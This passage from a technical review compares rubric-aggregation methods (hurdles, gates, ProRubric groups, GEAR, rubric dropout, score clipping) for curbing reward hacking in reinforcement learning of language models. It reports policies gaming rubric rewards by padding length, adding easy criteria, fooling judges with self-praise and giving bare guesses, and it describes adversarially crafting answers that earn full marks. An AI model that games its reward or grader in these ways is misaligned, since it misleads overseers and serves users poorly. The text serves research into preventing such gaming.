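Another response is to add criteria to the rubric as new faults appear. CARE adds vetoes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), which came earlier, adds ordinary weighted criteria. For each prompt, it pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a comparison policy, which is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step. A language model lists the differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover and turns them into criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written ones.

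They give a simple argument for why this should help. Let the true reward *U* be a weighted sum over all the criteria that matter, and let the rubric reward *R* include only those that someone has written down. The gap between the training updates that the two rewards would produce then has an upper limit:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

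Here *g<sub>U</sub>* and *g<sub>R</sub>* are the average updates under the two rewards. The square root measures how sensitive the policy is to changes in its parameters, and ‖*w<sub>I</sub>*‖<sub>1</sub> is the total weight of the unwritten criteria. Writing down more of these criteria lowers the limit, if they are the right ones and the judge applies them correctly.

The argument assumes that an answer's quality is the sum of its scores on separate criteria, so it understates the problem where a hurdle is appropriate. If the rubric omits a requirement that an answer must meet to have any value, it overstates a failing answer by that answer's entire score. The error can be as large as if criteria worth the whole scale were missing. This extension isn't in the paper, but it suggests that designers should look hardest for missing hurdles.

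Rezaei and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general and expert prompts. The table compares the human-written rubrics alone with three ways of adding to them. The first two columns use the study's own held-out prompts. The third uses AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with a baseline's, and the last adjusts that result for length.

| Rubric in training (general prompts) | Rubric score | Win rate | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
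|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 61.0 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Plus fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 59.1 | 44.4 | 30.3 |
| Plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 64.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Plus criteria from comparisons with the previous step | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

Comparing pairs worked best on every measure. On the expert prompts, it raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 36.2% to 38.1%. Using the same fixed requirements for every prompt did worse than adding nothing on three of the four measures.

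The last column is less encouraging because the gain over human-written rubrics on AlpacaEval shrinks from 8.6 points to 2.4 once the score accounts for length. Much of the gain may therefore come from longer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found that excess length was one of the faults rubrics failed to name. Some of the new criteria penalise it, such as one against "over-specification and over-enumeration", but each is one item among many, so an answer can make up the lost points on other criteria. CARE's results suggest that turning such criteria into gates might help but would be risky without a reference answer.

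The method can also miss a fault shared by the two policies it compares. The previous step's policy is nearly identical to the current one, so a slow drift towards padding should be hard to see in any single comparison. Comparing against the untrained model instead would make the drift more visible. That comparison gave better results on the length-adjusted score (31.5) and the win rate on expert prompts, though not on most other measures.

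### Repairing the rubric beforehand

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. The attack succeeds if the ordinary judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge, not bound by the rubric, confirms a serious defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

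One example is a rubric for the capital of France that checks only for "Paris". An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks until the rubric is repaired to include the missing fact.

The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when the method wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, and to 71.7% when it looked for loopholes without writing out an answer. In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three policies.

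Even so, the repaired rubrics misjudged nearly a quarter of the pairs. Those pairs were fixed in advance, whereas a policy has thousands of rollouts in which to find a gap that seven rounds of attack missed. The attacks also depend on the judge that marks them, so they wouldn't reveal a trick that works only on a different training judge or a defect that the quality judge overlooks.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues accept a repair to a rubric if it brings the bad answer below full marks. That rule suits a gate better than it suits their scoring, in which the reward is the share of criteria met. With ten criteria, an answer that the quality judge found seriously defective could still score 0.9 after a successful repair, which may be more than an honest but incomplete answer gets. Making the repaired criterion a gate would give the bad answer zero. Making every repaired criterion a gate would bring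 back the false fails, since a rubric could gain as many as seven gates this way, so a designer would have to decide which of the confirmed defects make an answer worthless.

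## Do other scoring designs resist gaming better than gates?

Few experiments compare gates directly with other scoring designs, and their results conflict. In one set of tests, a hurdle on correctness, which code checked against the right answer, usually did far better than a weighted sum and several other rules. In another, gates that relied on a language-model judge did worse than a weighted sum. The other designs often target weaknesses that a gate doesn't address, so a designer could combine them with one.

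### Groups of criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explains why a policy that maximises expected reward is drawn to compensation. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the policy meets criterion *i*, the expected reward under a weighted sum is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, however hard it is to meet. Deciding whether a patient needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model may lack, but any model can add a reminder to drink water. If the two criteria have equal weights, adding the reminder is the easier way to raise the score. This suggests that the reward encourages easy additions, but it doesn't prove that training will produce a model that relies on them.

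The proposed remedy, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort a rubric's criteria into two to five groups before training. Each group covers one phase of a protocol, such as ruling out emergencies, and earns its total weight *W<sub>k</sub>* only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent, the gain from improving criterion *i* in group *k* becomes

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell}\prod_{j \in k,\; j\neq i} p_j$$

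Suppose one group contains the right Lisbon flight, the fare and the baggage allowance, and the policy gets the flight right 20% of the time and the other two 90% of the time. An equally weighted sum rewards the same improvement in accuracy equally for all three. In the group, improving accuracy on the flight raises the expected score at a rate of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the group's share, while the rate for the fare is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the same improvement is worth 4.5 times as much on the flight. If the policy got each of the three right only 10% of the time, every rate would fall to 0.01, and the group would have the same sparse-reward problem as gates.

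Each group's description ends with a failure clause, which names a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group regardless of what else the answer contains. The clause works like a veto limited to one group. It can cover a fault that the original criteria left out, but only if the model that writes the clause includes it.

Points in one group can still make up for failure in another. In a published example, a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The 32 original criteria have a total weight of 233, which ProRubric divides among emergency recognition (59), possible causes (118), the expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that never recommends urgent care fails the first group but can still score 174/233, or about 0.75. A hurdle requiring that recommendation would give it zero. A grader could easily multiply the grouped score by the hurdle,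 but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't test the combination.

### Changing only the aggregation

The main experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical prompts, with three runs per reward. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician-written criteria, not used in training, for whether the answer gets the decision right for the specific user. The same language model judged both, and it agreed with physicians nearly as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a version of F1).

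| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric, no failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric, partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
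| ProRubric, a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Changing only how the judge combines the criteria, without rewording any of them, raised appropriateness by 9 to 11 points (fifth and sixth rows). Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help, which fits the earlier arithmetic on how large a weight must be to work like a hurdle.

In the last row, the design closest to a gate, the judge passes or fails the whole answer against one description that covers everything. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups of criteria, but coverage was lower, probably because all the answers in about two-thirds of the rollout groups got the same reward, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. The designs that worked all stopped rewarding each criterion separately. Strictness doesn't seem to be what helped, since partial credit for each group of criteria did about as well as pass-or-fail.

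None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. The untrained model's answers averaged about 3,000 characters, but answers averaged 11,700 after training on the weighted sum and 9,800 after ProRubric, and all of these rewards still gave credit for added material. The experimenters then added one criterion to every rubric, for whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the user. Appropriateness rose to 34.2 with the weighted sum, 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with one overall score. Some gain was expected because the new criterion largely overlaps with the physicians' criteria. Still, adding it helped the weighted sum about as much as grouping did, and the two gains were largely additive.

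A penalty for moving far from the untrained model also worked better with ProRubric than with the weighted sum. At a moderate setting, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. Fine-tuning on good answers, with no reward, did best in medicine. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness and about the same as ProRubric for coverage. But it lowered the model's score on a medical exam by 5.7 points, and a larger model's score on hard science questions by 12 points.

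Grouping was less useful in science, where criteria require whole derivations instead of mentions. On a similar measure of appropriateness, grouping the original criteria scored 2.6 points higher than the weighted sum in one run, while ProRubric's rewritten groups scored an average of 7.5 points higher across three runs. ProRubric also did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards exhaustive coverage of the literature.

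A hurdle could penalise a missing key recommendation more heavily than ProRubric does. In the edits to untrained answers described earlier, naming a test or drug without analysing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but ProRubric's score by only 2.2. Adding a needless high-risk test lowered ProRubric's score by 5.8, but deleting the key recommendation lowered it by just 2.2. Many of the affected groups had probably failed already, so the deletion could not reduce their credit further.

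### One overall score

In "implicit aggregation", Gunjal and colleagues let the judge combine the criteria. The judge reads the answer together with all the criteria and their labels, such as "Essential", and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum in their experiments, but they compared only these two methods and didn't test a gate.

In the table above, one overall score did as well as ProRubric without any regrouping. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 47.6 for appropriateness, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum. It gained 5 to 6 points over the weighted sum in dialogue but at most 3.2 in science.

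A judge that gives one overall score can give a low score to an answer with the wrong flight, even if the fare and baggage allowance are right. It can also penalize faults that no criterion covers. Adding a needless high-risk test, which no criterion forbade, lowered the overall score by 4.5 points. But no rule requires a large deduction for an omission, and deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

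A hurdle would take that decision away from the judge. The judge could check the hurdle first and give an overall score only to answers that pass. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* doesn't compare an overall score with a hurdle on one essential criterion. The closest comparison is with ProRubric's single group, which matched the overall score on appropriateness but scored 1.4 points lower on coverage.

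An overall score doesn't make the judge more accurate, and it may let one error affect more of the grade. Self-praise that fools the judge could raise the whole rating, not just one criterion's points. Nobody could tell from the rating which requirement the judge got wrong.

### A hurdle that code can check

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested a hurdle directly against other rules. They trained models on maths problems with two rewards. The main reward *P* is 1 if the final answer is correct, and the easier reward *A* is 1 if, for example, the response is under 200 tokens. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Their hurdle gives

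$$R = P \times \frac{1+\lambda A}{1+\lambda}$$

With *λ* = 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct but long one 0.5, and a correct and short one 1.

They also prove, in a simplified model, that training can favour compensation. The policy can pursue either an easy reward, which it always gets, or a hard one, which it gets only some of the time. Any rule that treats the two rewards alike gives the easy strategy a higher average, so an idealised form of GRPO converges to that strategy from any starting point. With the hurdle, it converges to the hard strategy as long as that strategy sometimes succeeds.

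The table shows the share of problems each trained model solved within four attempts. In the last two columns, the easy reward goes to any negative number. This rule is a planted flaw, and it matches the right answer only about 5% of the time.

| Reward | Short, 1.7B model | Short, 4B model | Negative, 1.7B model | Negative, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
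| Plain average | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
| Both required | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Hurdle on correctness | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the plain average and the reward for brevity, both models learned to give a bare guess of about nine tokens. Compared with training on correctness alone, the hurdle kept most of the accuracy and shortened the 4B model's responses by 44%. A weight of 0.9 on correctness protected the larger model from the negative-number trick but not the smaller one, so a designer couldn't have relied on that weighting.

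What the gate covered mattered more than whether there was one. The "both required" row is an all-or-nothing rule, and it failed about as badly as the average in three of the four columns. When brevity is also required, a long correct solution gets the same zero as a wrong one, while a quick guess is occasionally right.

Li, Woo and colleagues chose the hurdle automatically. They trained the model briefly on each reward alone and picked the reward that changed it least, because they expected an exploitable reward to pull the model towards unusual behaviour. The method picked correctness every time. It would take a lot of compute for a rubric with 30 criteria, since each criterion needs its own training run, and a reward that barely changes the model may still be a poor guide to quality.

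Their hurdle used code to compare each answer with a known solution, which few rubrics can do. The results are good evidence for a hurdle with a reliable check, but they don't show how well one would work with a judge that accepts an empty outline.

### Gates and an uncertain judge

Gates did much worse in the experiments of Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. A language model first works out which criteria depend on others. Credit for using evidence well, for example, should depend on the facts being right. A hard gate cancels the dependent criterion when its prerequisite fails. Their own method, GEAR, only reduces it. If the judge gives criterion *i* a score of *p<sub>i</sub>* and puts the probability of its one prerequisite at *q*, the criterion counts as

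$$\hat q_i = p_i\,[\,q + (1-q)\,\lambda\,]$$

where *λ* is 0.2 for a strong prerequisite and 0.6 for a weak one. Setting *λ* to 0 and forcing the judge to answer yes or no turns this back into a hard gate.

Suppose credit for the baggage allowance depends on the flight landing before noon. If the judge's confidence in the arrival time rises from 0.45 to 0.55, a hard gate with a pass mark of 0.5 raises the credit from zero to full, while GEAR raises it from 56% to 64%. When the flight is clearly wrong, the minor details keep a fifth of their value, so the score for the afternoon answer with every detail falls from 0.7 to 0.14, well below the morning answer's 0.5. But when every rollout in a group is wrong, GEAR has the same problem under GRPO as other forms of partial credit.

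| Scoring rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

These are averages over three benchmarks in health, writing and law, with three runs per setting. Hard gates did worse than the weighted sum on every benchmark with both models. These gates were milder than a hurdle, since failing a prerequisite cancelled only the criteria that depended on it.

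Lv and colleagues argue that hard gates are brittle when the judge's scores are noisy. That would help explain why the code-checked hurdle did so much better. But it doesn't explain why vetoes beat averaging in Li and colleagues' CARE experiment, which also used a language-model judge. Those vetoes may have worked because each targeted a specific trick, found with the help of a reference answer.

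The benchmark scores don't measure gaming directly. They come mostly from detailed rubrics, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that coverage can rise on HealthBench while appropriateness falls. But in a separate diagnostic, GEAR cut unearned credit by 96.5% relative to the weighted sum and kept more legitimate credit than hard gates. A designer can also easily combine GEAR with hard gates by setting *λ* to 0 for a prerequisite that code can check and leaving it higher for the rest.

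### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* aims to keep a policy from learning a particular judge's habits. At each training step, it removes a random share of the criteria, usually 30% to 50%, and scores all rollouts for a prompt on the rest. An opening summary that always satisfies "well-organized" then earns points only on the steps that include that criterion.

The experimenters checked this with the comparison described earlier between the training judge (here GPT-4o-mini) and a stronger judge, on prompts and rubrics not used in training. When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained without dropout, its medical score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. If the training judge were merely generous by a constant amount, it would give higher scores, but the stronger judge's scores wouldn't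 fall.

Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine and from 50.4 to 57.4 in science. The share of criteria that only the training judge accepted fell from 40.4% to 37.2% in medicine and from 37.3% to 29.5% in science. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. The medical gains are uncertain because nearly every setting was run only once. The exception was a 4-billion-parameter medical model, which scored 23.2 without dropout. With half the criteria dropped, it scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, so only one of the two runs showed a gain.

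Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, and it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the reported comparisons.

Dropout doesn't remove compensation. Randomly removing criteria shrinks every rollout's expected advantage by the same factor before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so an answer that gains from minor details still gains on average. Dropout also doesn't add criteria for faults missing from the rubric. Any benefit must come from the extra noise, which is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on one criterion.

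Including a gate among the criteria that can be dropped would weaken it considerably. In the main example, a gate deters gaming as long as the judge misses the trick less than 63% of the time. If the gate is missing on half the steps and average scores otherwise stay the same, that limit falls to 30%. *Rubric Dropout* suggests exempting criteria "that must never be dropped", which would solve this problem, but doesn't test it.

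The one direct comparison comes from Li, Woo and colleagues, who added a third reward to their maths experiment so that a model could earn points for correctness, brevity and negative answers. With dropout, the policy exploited both easy rewards and correctness fell severely, while the hurdle kept accuracy substantially higher. This is a harsh test for dropout, which the original experiments used on rubrics averaging about 30 criteria. The original method also always keeps at least three criteria, so it would have had nothing to drop here unless Li, Woo and colleagues changed that rule.

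Changing the weights during training, instead of removing criteria, still produces a summed score and has had mixed results. *Rubric Dropout* tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the rollouts differ, and the stronger judge's medical score fell to 27.0, below the run with no intervention. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shifts weight towards rewards that are lagging, unstable or no longer improving, and reports better results than both fixed weights and other methods that change them.

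### Limiting extreme scores

Some judges return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. Fan, Wu and colleagues (*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, 2026) measure this confidence as the difference between the log-probabilities that the judge assigns to "Yes" and "No". They define a criterion's reward gain as the average score of answers that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. In one dataset the gain averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion whose gain is one standard deviation above average therefore counts roughly two and a half times as much as one whose gain is one standard deviation below, even if the designer weighted them equally.

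Equalising the gains made the rankings worse. With a small Mistral model as judge, the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because the correction magnified the noise in criteria with small gains. Fan and colleagues limit extreme scores instead. For each group of rollouts, they split all the scores into a low and a high cluster and take the median of each. They then move any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median, so no single criterion can dominate the comparison.

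This raised the share of correctly ordered groups from 75.3% to 77.2% with the Mistral judge and from 84.9% to 85.4% with a stronger one. The effect in training was larger. A model trained on the limited scores scored 52.2 on WritingBench, compared with 45.8 for one trained on the raw scores and 43.3 before training, averaged over three runs.

The method reduces the influence of an overconfident judge, but its main test assumes that meeting some criteria can make up for failing others. The test counts a ranking as correct if it orders answers by how many criteria they meet, so the afternoon flight with all seven details should rank above the morning flight with two. The method also can't detect a fault that no criterion covers. Fan and colleagues didn't compare it with a gate or measure reward hacking.

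A designer could add a hurdle, but multiplying a failing answer's score by zero could raise it, because log-probability differences are often negative. In one published example, the lower limit was −3.75. If the answers that pass the hurdle average −1, a failing answer's zero is above that average. The designer would have to rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 before applying the hurdle. The pass mark would also have to use the judge's original score, because the limits change with each group of rollouts.
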